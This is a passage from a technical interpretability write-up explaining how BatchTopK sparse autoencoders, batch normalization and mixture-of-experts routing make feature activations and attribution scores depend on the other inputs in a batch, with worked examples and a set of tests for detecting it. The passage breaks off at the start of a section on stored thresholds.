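The score that takes the least computation multiplies a value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to multiplying each coefficient of a linear model by its variable, and gives $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ as a case where it fails. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it alone produced the output.

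Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness:

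$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

*Axiomatic Attribution* applies the method to pixels and words, but it works equally well for SAE features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls this one the most widely used in its family.

Ablation scores a feature without using gradients. The researcher sets the feature to zero, runs the model again and takes the change in the output as the score. This requires a separate run for every active feature, which the *circuit-tracer* paper says takes a lot of compute even for small models.

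Activation patching replaces a feature's value with its value on another prompt instead of with zero. The clean prompt could be "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with a tennis player's name. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, gives one feature the value it had on the clean prompt, and measures how much this restores the answer "basketball". Doing this for every feature again takes a lot of compute. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, researchers therefore typically use attribution patching, a linear approximation that multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient.

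### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph applies the gradient method to pairs of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s(x)\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation. To compute it, the method holds the attention patterns and the model's other nonlinear parts at the values they had on the prompt. What remains is linear, so a feature's pre-activation is simply the sum of its incoming edges. The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and the other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball.

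*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the method, separates a circuit into a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input. Batch coupling would add a part that depends on the other inputs in the batch, but the graph would not show this part separately because it is included in $f_s$.

The published graphs don't have this problem. *Circuit Tracing* uses JumpReLU features, and the TopK transcoders that *circuit-tracer* now supports, according to Neuronpedia, select features for each token separately. If a researcher left a BatchTopK transcoder in training mode, another input in the batch could switch off a feature and remove its node from the graph. The feature's contribution would then move to an error node, which represents what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The contributions would still add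 up correctly, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researcher could not trace that contribution any further back.

Within a single prompt, the graph's edges run only from a token to the same or later positions. If a later token raises the cutoff and switches off a feature at an earlier token, the graph has no edge to represent that influence.

*Circuit Tracing* also estimates how strongly two features interact across many texts. One of its measures multiplies a fixed weight by the source feature's average activation, counting each text in proportion to the target feature's activation. With the earlier cutoffs of 1.0 and 3.0, BatchTopK keeps a pre-activation of 2.2 only half the time. If a weak source feature has this value whenever a strong target is active, its average is 1.1 instead of 2.2, and the estimated interaction is half what it should be.

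### One backward pass for a whole batch

Computing gradients for a batch of $n$ inputs should take $n$ backward passes, one from each output. A common shortcut adds up the outputs and runs a single backward pass from the total. For input $x_i$, this gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_{j} F_j(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \ne i}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

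The first term on the right is the gradient the researcher wants. The others are cross terms, the effects of $x_i$ on the outputs for other inputs. In a batch-invariant system, each output depends only on its own input, so every cross term is zero and the single pass gives each input its own gradient. If an output also depends on another input, the single pass wrongly adds that dependence to the other input's score.

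The software gives no warning of this. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* describes the result as the "sum of gradients of outputs with respect to the inputs", which is accurate but easy to overlook. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, passes all the outputs of a batch to this function at once, as an error log on the site Lightrun shows.

### Batch normalization can reduce every score to zero

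Let $u_i$ be a unit's value on input $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ its normalized value in training mode, before the layer applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Let $\sigma$ be the number that the layer divides by, including the small constant $\epsilon$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{n} - \frac{\hat{x}_i\,\hat{x}_j}{n}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The $1/n$ appears because raising $u_i$ also raises the batch mean, and the last term because it changes the standard deviation. Adding this up over all the outputs $j$ gives

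$$\sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 - 1 - \frac{\hat{x}_i}{n}\sum_j \hat{x}_j\right) = 0$$

because the normalized values sum to zero. That also explains the result without any calculus: the total is zero whatever the inputs are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The formulas that Ioffe and Szegedy give for the backward pass lead to the same answer if a gradient of 1 arrives at every normalized value. So if a feature is a linear function of the normalized values, the shortcut gives every input a score of exactly zero for it.

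In the earlier batch with values of 4, 2 and 0, raising the first value by a small amount changes its own normalized value by +0.102 times that amount and the other two by −0.204 and +0.102 times that amount. These three terms sum to zero.

A larger batch helps with BatchTopK dashboards but not with these attribution scores. With 4,096 inputs, a typical cross term is about 1/4,096 the size of an input's own gradient, but the 4,095 cross terms together cancel that gradient exactly.

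A ReLU after the layer makes the mistake harder to notice, because the scores vary instead of all being zero. In the same batch, only the first input then has an output above zero, so the total equals that input's output. The shortcut gives a gradient of 0.102 to both the first and third inputs, although the unit is off for the third and a small change would not turn it on.

The forum thread *Gradient w.r.t. Inputs using BatchNorm* contains an example of the linear case. A PyTorch user fed 100 numbers between 0 and 1 through a small network, summed the outputs and took the gradient with respect to the inputs. The gradient looked fine without batch normalization and in evaluation mode, but made little sense in training mode. The network's output came from a linear layer right after the normalization, so the exact gradient was zero at every point and the plotted curve can only have been rounding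 error.

Running a separate backward pass from each output removes the cross terms, but the remaining gradient still depends on the other inputs in the batch. In the example, it is 0.102, compared with 0.5 in evaluation mode with a stored standard deviation of 2. In a batch of two, it is zero for both inputs. In *Structural implications of batch normalization*, Felix Dangel makes a similar point about gradients with respect to a network's weights. With a batch normalization layer in training mode, a gradient for a single example does not exist. The software returns the gradient of one component of the batch's output, which depends on all the examples. Dangel calls this a "per-component" gradient.

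Researchers rarely choose training mode for attribution, but they may switch to it because of an error message. Captum's *FAQ* discusses the message "cudnn RNN backward can only be called in training mode", which can appear when someone computes gradients for a recurrent network on a graphics processor. Switching the whole model to training mode in response also switches its batch normalization layers. The FAQ recommends turning off the cuDNN library instead, which lets the model stay in evaluation mode.

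### A precedent from image generation

Researchers who trained image generators had to deal with this dependence years before SAEs became popular. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce images and a second, the critic, to tell them from real ones. To keep the critic's output from changing too abruptly, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, added a penalty for each input $\hat{x}$ (here a random mixture of a real and a generated image):

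$$\lambda\,\big(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1\big)^2, \qquad \lambda = 10$$

$D$ is the critic's output, and the penalty is lowest when the gradient has length 1. Most earlier systems used batch normalization in both networks. Gulrajani and colleagues removed it from the critic because it turns a function from one input to one output into a function from a batch of inputs to a batch of outputs. Their penalty applies to the gradient for each input separately, so it isn't valid with batch normalization. They found that critics performed well without it and recommended layer normalization instead, because it doesn't introduce correlations between examples.

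The zero-gradient result implies that the penalty would not constrain a critic ending in batch normalization and a linear layer if the code used the summed-output shortcut. Every gradient would have a length of zero, so the penalty would be 10 for every input, whatever the critic had learned.

### Gradients and ablation disagree under BatchTopK

BatchTopK causes the opposite problem, because its gradients treat the set of active features as fixed and so miss the competition between inputs for places in that set. It never rescales the values it keeps, so the derivative of an activation with respect to its own pre-activation is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. All the cross terms are zero, except where a feature is exactly at the cutoff and no derivative exists. The summed-output shortcut therefore gives the same gradients as separate passes. Ablation does include the competition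 if the researcher removes a feature before BatchTopK selects which ones to keep.

Input A from the earlier example has pre-activations of 5.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.3, with k = 2. Suppose, for simplicity, that the output for each input is the sum of its activations. The gradient score of A's feature 1 is then always 5.0. Setting the feature to zero before selection frees a place, and the batch determines which feature takes it:

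| Batch | Gradient score | Ablation score (fall in A's output) | Feature that takes the free place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5.0 | 3.8 | A's feature 3, at 1.2 |
| A and B | 5.0 | 5.0 | B's feature 2, at 0.8 |
| A and C | 5.0 | 5.0 | C's feature 4, at 2.5 |
| A, B and C | 5.0 | 3.8 | A's feature 3, at 1.2 |

If the researcher measures the total output of the batch instead of A's alone, the ablation scores are 3.8, 4.2, 2.5 and 3.8. None of these scores reflects the model's computation on A, because the SAE imposes a limit on the number of active features that the model does not have.

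Companions can also appear to cause A's output. In the batch with C, ablating C's features 1 and 2 frees two places. C's feature 4 fills one, and A's feature 2 fills the other with an activation of 2.2. This raises A's output from 5.0 to 7.2, although A itself is unchanged. The gradient of A's output with respect to C's features is still zero.

When such a gap appears, the gradient score is the one that correctly leaves out the companions. A researcher would probably still blame the gradient, because gradient scores are known to be approximations and the *circuit-tracer* paper describes them as faster but of lower quality than ablation.

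The gap is usually modest for strong features. The feature that takes the free place can't be larger than the old cutoff, so if a feature at 8 loses its place in a batch with a cutoff of 2, the replacement contributes at most a quarter as much, unless it has an unusually strong effect on the output. Ablating after selection removes the gap. *Circuit Tracing* does this by modifying activations that the transcoder has already computed. But this can't restore features that another input in the batch has already switched off. A's feature 2 gets a score of zero from both methods when A is batched with C, and 2.2 from both when A is in a batch by itself.

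### Integrated gradients with shared steps

Software can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at a number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and noted that the steps can run as a batch. By default, Captum uses 50 steps and processes all the steps of all the inputs together. Four images become a batch of 200, so each image is processed alongside mostly faded versions of itself and the other three.

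A batch normalization layer in training mode can make every integrated gradients score zero. Adding the same amount to a unit's value in every row of the batch doesn't change the normalized values, so the unit's gradients sum to zero over the rows, whatever layers come next. For a single image with equally weighted steps, integrated gradients adds up these gradients, so every pixel gets a score of zero if the network starts with a fully connected layer followed by batch normalization. Captum's default method weights the steps unequally, so its scores would not be zero, but they would come entirely from the differences between the weights.

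Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the output, but this may not help. If the researcher computes $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ one image at a time, in software that accepts a batch of one, this layer sets both to the same value. The change in the output is then zero, which matches the sum of the scores.

With BatchTopK, shared steps mix up the features. Take A by itself, and scale its pre-activations up from zero in four equal steps, again with k = 2 and an output equal to the sum of the activations:

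| | Each step in its own batch | All four steps in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Score of feature 2 | 2.2 | 1.65 |
| Score of feature 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum of scores | 7.2 | 6.95 |

In the shared batch, the strong final steps take up places that would otherwise go to the weak early ones. Feature 2 is off at the first step and loses a quarter of its score, while feature 3, which is never on when A runs alone, gets some credit. The scores should add up to 7.2 and fall only 3.5% short, which most researchers would accept as normal approximation error.

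Captum's integrated gradients method has a setting that splits its steps into smaller batches, which the Captum FAQ recommends to users who run out of memory. If activations depend on the other inputs in the batch, using this setting would change the scores. Captum's ablation method processes one change to the input at a time by default, although users can combine several to save time. With default settings, the two methods therefore compute their scores from differently composed batches.

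### Paths that cross the cutoff

Running every step separately does not fully solve the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that the proof of completeness assumes $F$ is continuous, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) likewise lists completeness among the properties that hold when the model is smooth along the path. Unlike networks built from ReLUs, BatchTopK is not continuous, because a feature's activation jumps from zero to the cutoff's value when it reaches the cutoff. The gradient on either side doesn't include this jump.

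Suppose that A's pre-activations again rise from zero while its companion stays the same, with one batch for each step. Feature 1 ends at 5.0 in every case, but its score depends on where it switched on:

| Companion | Value at which feature 1 switches on | Integrated-gradients score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The feature's final activation and its gradient at A are the same in all three cases, yet C halves its score. A completeness check reveals the shortfall here because the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Increasing the number of steps, the usual remedy, can't fix this because the jump happens at a single point, so the missing amount is the same with 50 steps or 5,000.

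JumpReLU features have a similar shortfall, equal to the feature's threshold. Integrated gradients therefore underestimates them too, but by the same amount in every batch, so the scores for different inputs remain comparable.

### Clean and corrupted prompts in one batch

Patching compares two runs, and the obvious way to save time is to put the clean and corrupted prompts into the same batch. Let A be the clean prompt and C the corrupted one, reduced to one token each. Attribution patching multiplies each feature's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted values:

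| Feature | Difference with both in one BatchTopK batch | Difference with a fixed threshold of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0 | 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0 |
| 2 | 0 − 4.0 = −4.0 | 2.2 − 4.0 = −1.8 |
| 3 | 0 − 3.0 = −3.0 | 0 − 3.0 = −3.0 |
| 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

In the shared batch, feature 2 seems to matter more than twice as much as it should and ranks first, ahead of feature 3. Feature 4 drops out of the ranking, although it differs between the prompts. If the researcher investigates only the top-ranked feature, they will study the wrong one.

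Batch normalization in training mode discards even more information about how strongly a unit responds. In a batch of one clean and one corrupted image, every unit that responds to the corruption, however weakly, has a normalized value of +1 on one image and −1 on the other, so the difference is always 2.

In a mixture-of-experts model, clean and corrupted prompts in the same batch share each expert's limited capacity. If the clean prompt comes first, the corrupted one may lose an expert's contribution at words that are identical in both, and patching would attribute this loss to the name that differs between the prompts.

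Putting all the clean prompts in one batch and all the corrupted prompts in another prevents direct competition within a pair, but the two batches can still have different cutoffs. Suppose the cutoff is 2.0 for the clean prompts and 2.4 for the corrupted ones, perhaps because the replacement names are unusual and have many large pre-activations. A feature with a pre-activation of 2.2 on both versions of a prompt then has an activation of 2.2 on the clean version and zero on the corrupted one. It gets a score even though the corruption didn't change its pre-activation. Because each batch has a single cutoff, the error goes in the same direction for every pair and doesn't average out.

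## Tests that reveal batch dependence

A test for batch dependence has to keep one input fixed and change the number, content or order of the other inputs in the batch. If the system is batch-invariant, the fixed input's activations stay the same. Each kind of change misses some mechanisms, so a researcher needs to try several. Rerunning the analysis on an identical batch cannot reveal batch dependence, because it gives identical values.

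### A test procedure

The procedure below needs about 20 probe prompts of different lengths and kinds. The function `record` runs a list of prompts as one batch and returns every feature's pre-activation and activation at every token.

```
# Use the same code, mode and precision as for the dashboard.
# Work on copies of the model and the SAE.

for each probe x:
    alone[x] = record([x])

    # Companions and order
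    for n in (2, 8, 32):
        for kind in (unrelated texts, same document,
                     dense code, repetitive text):
            others = n - 1 prompts of this kind, of varied length
            for slot in (first, random, last):
                batch = others, with x inserted at slot
                compare(alone[x], record(batch)[slot])

    # Copies
    for n in (2, 8, 32):
        for each result r in record(n copies of x):
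            compare(alone[x], r)

    # Prefix
    for y in (dense code, repetitive text, natural continuation):
        compare(alone[x], record([x + y]) at the tokens of x)

# Top examples
for seed in (1, 2):
    shuffle the corpus with this seed, then cut it into batches
    top[seed] = the 20 strongest examples of each feature
for each feature i:
    overlap[i] = (examples in both top[1][i] and top[2][i]) / 20

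compare(u, v):
    largest difference = max |u - v| over tokens and features
    flips      = (token, feature) pairs that are on in only one of u, v
    flip share = flips / pairs that are on in u, in v or in both
```

With 128-token prompts, the part of the test on batch companions and order takes 720 batches, or about 1.3 million tokens, which is a little over a quarter of the text used for Neuronpedia's "density" dashboard.

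The SAE's mode matters most, because if the test script puts the SAE into evaluation mode and the dashboard script did not, the test passes even though the dashboard is wrong. Running the test on copies of the SAE keeps it from altering the stored threshold or the running averages.

Engineers already use tests like this for language models. vllm-ascend, a Huawei project that adapts vLLM to the company's processors, has a test that runs a "needle" prompt, "There once was a", by itself. The test then inserts the needle at a random place among random filler prompts, in batches of 72 to 144, and compares the generated text. This comparison can miss small numerical differences, because the text changes only when a different token ranks first. A stricter test in the same file runs 32 prompts one by one and then all together, and requires the log-probabilities of the generated tokens to match bit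 for bit.

The file also contains an inverse test, which turns batch invariance off and fails if it finds no differences. Interpretability researchers can easily do the same by switching the SAE to BatchTopK's training rule, or the model's normalization layers to training mode, and checking that the procedure reports a failure. Without this check, the procedure might pass only because it compares the wrong arrays.

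### Largest difference, flips and overlap

Take input A from the earlier example, with k = 2. Alone, its features 1 and 2 are on, at 5.0 and 2.2. Comparing this with the three mixed batches gives:

| Batch | Largest difference | Features that flip | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 | Feature 3 turns on | 1/3 |
| A and C | 2.2 | Feature 2 turns off | 1/2 |
| A, B and C | 0 | None | 0 |

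The last row shows why testing a single batch is not enough. The effects of B and C on A happen to cancel out, so A passes even though its activations depend on both.

The flip share uses the active features as its denominator because nearly all features are off on any token. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and k = 32, and four features flip per token, each from about 2 to zero. Those four are roughly an eighth of the active features but only 0.02% of all features. The average absolute difference over all features is 0.0005, which looks like rounding error even though the largest difference is about 2.

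Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, also hides flips. If a token's activations form a vector with norm 50, losing a feature whose activation was 2 lowers the similarity only from 1 to 0.9992.

Averaging can also hide the damage to top-example lists. Suppose that 5% of features are weak and keep only half of their top 20 after a reshuffle, while the rest keep all of theirs. The average overlap is still 97.5%. It is better to inspect the features with the lowest overlap, starting with those whose activations are always small.

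Some mismatches in these lists are harmless. Bfloat16 has only 128 values between 4 and 8, so if the software stores activations in that format, many examples can tie for twentieth place. Breaking ties by each example's fixed position in the original corpus prevents these mismatches. Features with fewer than 20 active examples need a smaller denominator.

### Single versus batched

The broadest of these tests compares an input's activations when it is run alone with its activations in a mixed batch. It can detect BatchTopK's training rule, batch normalization in training mode, overfull experts, rounding and faulty padding.

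Padding can cause batch dependence independently of features or experts. To process texts of different lengths together, software fills up the shorter ones with dummy tokens and passes the model a mask so that attention ignores them. If the mask or the position numbering is wrong, the activations on every shorter text depend on the length of the longest text in the batch. Padding can also affect the SAE. If a script passes the dummy tokens to BatchTopK in training mode, each one adds k to the number of activations kept across the batch, and the real tokens share whatever part of that total the dummy tokens leave unused.

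Such errors can depend on the exact amount of padding. *Bug Report*, a post by atbolsh on Hugging Face's site, describes a prompt for a Gemma 4 model whose most likely next token became an audio marker when exactly seven padding tokens preceded the prompt. Neighbouring amounts of padding caused no problem. Two versions of the software produced the same corrupted numbers to the last bit. A test with companions of one length would probably have missed this error, so the procedure varies their length.

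Hugging Face tests its widely used Transformers library of open models by comparing single and batched outputs. *Release v4.39.0* lists the addition of "tests for batching support". In the 2024 version of the code, the test runs a small batch, runs its first row again alone, and compares the outputs, including the vectors at every layer. For text models, the largest absolute difference must not exceed 0.001. For models that take images or sound, the same limit applies to the cosine distance over a whole output. The results need only be "nearly the same", according to comments in the code, because matrix multiplications of different shapes often round differently.

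This is a good test of a library's code, but passing it doesn't show that a dashboard's activations are independent of the batch. The test always uses evaluation mode, so it can't catch batch dependence that arises when a researcher's script runs in training mode. It also checks only the first row. Where experts fill up in batch order, that row is the least exposed to other inputs, because later inputs can take only its second-choice experts, as Hayes and colleagues explain. According to Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, the shared tests also use tiny models with random weights. A random router may spread tokens over the experts very differently from a trained one, so an overflow that is common in the real model might never occur in the test.

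It is unclear whether SAE libraries run a comparable test. The SAELens library from Decode Research saves BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold, but a researcher who loads one into other code still has to check it for batch dependence.

With batch normalization in training mode, a batch of one gives only zeros or an error, so it is better to compare an input's activations across two batches that contain different other inputs.

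### Batches of identical copies

Filling a batch with copies of the probe input is the easiest way to vary the batch size, but it doesn't detect BatchTopK's batch dependence. With n copies, every pre-activation appears n times, so the n × k largest that BatchTopK keeps are n copies of the input's k largest. Each copy keeps the same features it would keep alone. The test also misses the batch dependence of batch normalization, because n copies have the same mean and variance as one.

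Batches made of copies of one input are still useful for finding a cause, because they change the batch size without adding new content. If activations differ between one copy and eight, the likely causes are rounding, experts that fill up in order, or a rule like the one in the Kempner Institute's library, which divides a fixed total of activations among the inputs, however many there are. If activations stay the same across batches of copies but change in mixed batches, they depend on the content of the other inputs.

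In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change*, nnethercott ran two sentences through DistilBERT, a small language model, and found that the outputs changed with batching and padding. Another user then ran batches of one, two and three copies of a single prompt through Llama 3 8B, and the outputs differed. The differences disappeared when the user switched from bfloat16 to the more precise format float32, which suggests that rounding caused them.

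### The prefix test

Comparing a prompt's activations when it runs alone and in a batch can't detect competition between tokens within that prompt. Suppose a script applies a BatchTopK SAE in training mode to one prompt at a time. The single-versus-batched test passes perfectly because other prompts in the model's batch never enter the same SAE call, but the tokens of each prompt still compete for places among the activations that BatchTopK keeps.

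The prefix test adds text after the probe and checks that the features at the probe's tokens stay the same. With A alone as the prompt, appending C turns off A's feature 2, and appending B turns on A's feature 3. For a left-to-right model, either change is a failure.

A natural continuation is a weak test because it usually has about as many large pre-activations per token as the text before it, so it hardly moves the cutoff. Dense code and repetitive text move the cutoff in opposite directions and are more likely to cause flips. Appending token IDs is also safer than appending characters, because tokenizers sometimes merge the end of one string with the beginning of the next, which would change the probe's last token.

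The test can also reveal overfull experts. A longer prompt raises each expert's capacity, so an expert that had no room for a token in the short version may process it in the long one. The added tokens may also fill places that other tokens would have had in their second-choice experts.

Not every model needs to pass this test. BERT and similar models use the text on both sides of a token, so later text is a legitimate part of their input. For these models, the test should hold the whole text fixed, and the SAE's batch should still make no difference to its output for that text. One can check this by recording the model's vectors for the complete text once, then passing them to the SAE in batches of different sizes. This check is useful for any model because it tests the SAE separately from everything before it.

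### Reordering a batch and reshuffling the corpus

"Shuffle the data and run it again" can mean two experiments. Reordering keeps the same inputs in each batch and changes only their positions. Reshuffling mixes the whole corpus before splitting it into batches, so each input is batched with different inputs.

Suppose four inputs are run in batches of two, first as (A, B) and (C, D). Reordering within each batch gives (B, A) and (D, C). A is still batched with B, so under BatchTopK features 1, 2 and 3 stay on for A. Reshuffling across batches might give (A, C) and (B, D), and then only feature 1 is on for A.

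Neither BatchTopK nor batch normalization depends on the order of inputs in the batch, except that the software may break an exact tie at BatchTopK's cutoff in favour of whichever value comes first. A system can therefore pass any number of reordering tests even if its activations for one input depend heavily on the other inputs in the batch.

Reordering a batch reveals experts that fill up in sequence and kernels, such as stream-k, whose rounding depends on a row's place. As a precaution against deliberate interference, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the batch twice in different orders for particularly sensitive queries, and investigating if the outputs differ significantly. The choice of orders matters. Suppose an input in a batch of eight loses its expert only when it is in the last place. Two random orders would give different results for that input only 22% of the time, whereas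 running it once in the first place and once in the last would always expose the problem.

Reshuffling changes which other inputs share a batch with each input, so it also reveals the batch dependence in BatchTopK's training rule and in batch normalization. It works only if it mixes the units that share a batch. Shuffling whole prompts keeps each token with the other tokens from its own prompt. If the SAE receives one prompt at a time, shuffling prompts changes nothing, and only the prefix test can help.

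### The gradient test

Programming errors can also mix up inputs. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, describes a fairly common one, in which code rearranges an array incorrectly and so combines information from different examples. The network usually still trains reasonably well, because it learns to ignore the other examples. To find such errors, Karpathy recommends adding up all the outputs for one example $i$, running the backward pass to the inputs, and checking that only example $i$ has a non-zero gradient. For a batch-invariant system,

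$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_m F_{i,m}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne i,$$

where $F_{i,m}$ is output $m$ for example $i$. In a language model, $x_j$ stands for the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, since one can't take a gradient with respect to a word.

These gradients are the cross terms that distort attribution scores when software adds up a whole batch's outputs. Using the outputs of one example keeps these terms from cancelling. In the earlier batch with values of 4, 2 and 0, the first input's normalized value responds twice as strongly to the second input as to the first, so batch normalization fails the test.

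One backward pass from a single row's output checks whether it depends on any other row in the batch. The test needs no tolerance for rounding, because if the rows don't affect each other, the software multiplies zeros and the gradients on the other rows are exactly zero. Karpathy notes that the same method can check whether a model's output at one position depends only on earlier positions, which makes it a gradient version of the prefix test.

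With a batch of two, the test wrongly passes batch normalization because all its gradients are practically zero. Three inputs are enough to avoid this. The gradient with respect to the example's own input should be clearly different from zero. If it isn't, the sum of the outputs may be constant by design, and a randomly weighted sum is a better choice.

The gradient test doesn't detect batch dependence in BatchTopK, however many inputs are used. The other inputs in the batch change an input's activations only in jumps, and the gradient with respect to those other inputs is zero between jumps. The test also fails for mixture-of-experts layers that drop tokens, for the same reason.

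The remedy is to make a large change instead of an infinitesimal one. The companion test from the procedure does this by replacing a companion with a very different text and recording the input again. The gradient test therefore supplements the comparisons for models with batch normalization or hand-written array code, but does not replace them.

### Rounding or coupling

Rounding alone may cause a comparison to fail. remi-or (2026), in *[CB] Ensure parallel decoding test passes using FA*, describes a Hugging Face test that required two parallel streams of text generation to match. The test failed intermittently, although the attention mask was correct, because the attention routine it used was not batch-invariant. The developers switched the test to a different routine.

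The size of a difference does not show whether rounding caused it, because rounding can switch off a JumpReLU feature near its threshold or, as Hugging Face warns, change which expert handles a token.

Repeating the test in higher precision distinguishes rounding errors from batch dependence. Bfloat16 keeps 8 significant binary digits and float32 keeps 24, so typical rounding errors shrink by a factor of about 65,000. For a JumpReLU SAE, this lowers the earlier estimate from one rounding flip in ten tokens to one in about 650,000. The estimate for BatchTopK with a batch of 16 tokens stays at four flips per token, because the cutoff moves just as far in any format. Both the model and the SAE must run in the higher precision, and on some graphics processors the user also has to turn off a setting that lowers the precision of float32 multiplication.

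Float32 needs twice the memory of bfloat16, so the forum user who tested Llama 3 8B had to move part of the model to the CPU. An alternative is to use batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, but its developers have verified it on many models, including Gemma 2 2B and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3-30B. With this mode on, a test can require the model's vectors to match bit for bit. The mode covers only the server's own operations, so an SAE attached to the server needs a separate check.

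Pre-activations also help locate the cause, which is why `record` returns them. If all of a token's pre-activations are identical in two batches but a feature is active in only one, the selection rule caused the difference. If the pre-activations differ, the cause is earlier, in the model or in rounding.

### Setting a tolerance

An absolute tolerance means little without the scale of the numbers. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, but the products being summed were as large as a million. Hugging Face's limit of 0.001 would be too strict for an SAE in bfloat16, where rounding steps are often larger than that.

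A workable rule treats changes in a feature's value separately from flips, where the feature is on in one batch and off in the other. For features that are on in both batches, the rule allows a relative difference of a few steps of the number format, which is one or two per cent in bfloat16. Comparing batches of identical copies can show whether this tolerance is reasonable, because in a model without expert capacity limits the differences between them come almost entirely from rounding.

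Whether a flip is acceptable depends on how far the activation was from the threshold. In an SAE with a fixed threshold of 2.01, rounding error could explain a feature going from 2.016 to zero, but not one going from 2.5 to zero, unless its pre-activation also fell far enough to cross the threshold. In float32 there should be practically no flips, so even a few among 20 probes are worth investigating.

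The test is much more sensitive than a dashboard. By the earlier estimate, BatchTopK's training rule typically changes about 0.3 features per token in a batch of 4,096 well-mixed tokens, so 100 probe tokens would show around 30 flips, but a dashboard made from such batches would be almost correct. A failed test therefore shows that coupling exists, and the overlap of the top-example lists shows whether it matters for a given feature.

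Passing these tests shows only that activations don't depend on the batch. The activations could still be wrong. For example, if the stored threshold in Stevens's code is still zero, far too many features are active, but every comparison between batches would pass.

### What an average of exactly k means

Automated tests like those in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, which verify that the average number of active features equals k, do not check for batch invariance. All four batches in the example with A, B and C would pass, including those in which A gains or loses a feature.

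An average of exactly k active features per input can be a warning sign of batch dependence. With a fixed threshold, the average varies from batch to batch. For k = 32 and batches of 256 unrelated tokens, the earlier guesses imply a standard deviation of about one feature. Only a rule that counts across the batch gives an average of exactly k every time while the counts for individual inputs differ. The GFlowNet paper reports an average of 64.000 for k = 64, with no variation between five training runs and with different counts for different molecules, which matches BatchTopK's training rule. Anyone with saved activations can look for this pattern without running the model again, provided they know which inputs shared a batch.

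### Mechanisms and tests

Comparing an input alone with the same input in varied batches reveals nearly every mechanism of batch dependence, as long as the SAE receives those batches whole. The prefix test covers the case where it does not, and the other tests mainly help find the cause. In the table, "yes" means the test can reveal the mechanism, and the last column describes what happens to the differences when the researcher repeats the comparison in higher precision.

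| Mechanism | Alone vs mixed batch | Copies | Prefix | Reordered batch | Reshuffled corpus | Gradient | Higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK in training mode | Yes | No | Yes | Only exact ties | Yes | No | Remain |
| Fixed total of activations per batch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only exact ties | Yes | No | Remain |
| Batch normalization in training mode | Yes | No | Rarely relevant (image models) | No | Yes | Yes, with three or more inputs | Remain |
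| Experts that fill up in batch order | Yes, best in the last slot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Remain |
| Experts that drop the lowest scores | Yes | No | Yes | Only exact ties | Yes | No | Remain |
| Faulty padding | Yes, if lengths vary | No | No | No | Yes, if lengths vary | Only at the padding tokens | Remain |
| Rounding that depends on batch size | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if batch shapes change | No | Shrink |
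| Rounding that depends on position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Shrink |
| Eight-bit scale shared by the batch | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unreliable | Disappear with the eight-bit format |

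## Making activations independent of the batch, and what it costs

After training a BatchTopK SAE, the researcher replaces its cutoff, which changes from batch to batch, with a single stored threshold that applies to every input. This removes the batch dependence that arises inside the SAE. The underlying model needs separate fixes, such as stored statistics for batch normalization and batch-invariant kernels to keep rounding from varying with the batch.

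### From many cutoffs to one threshold

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* defines the threshold as the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest activation that survives in each:

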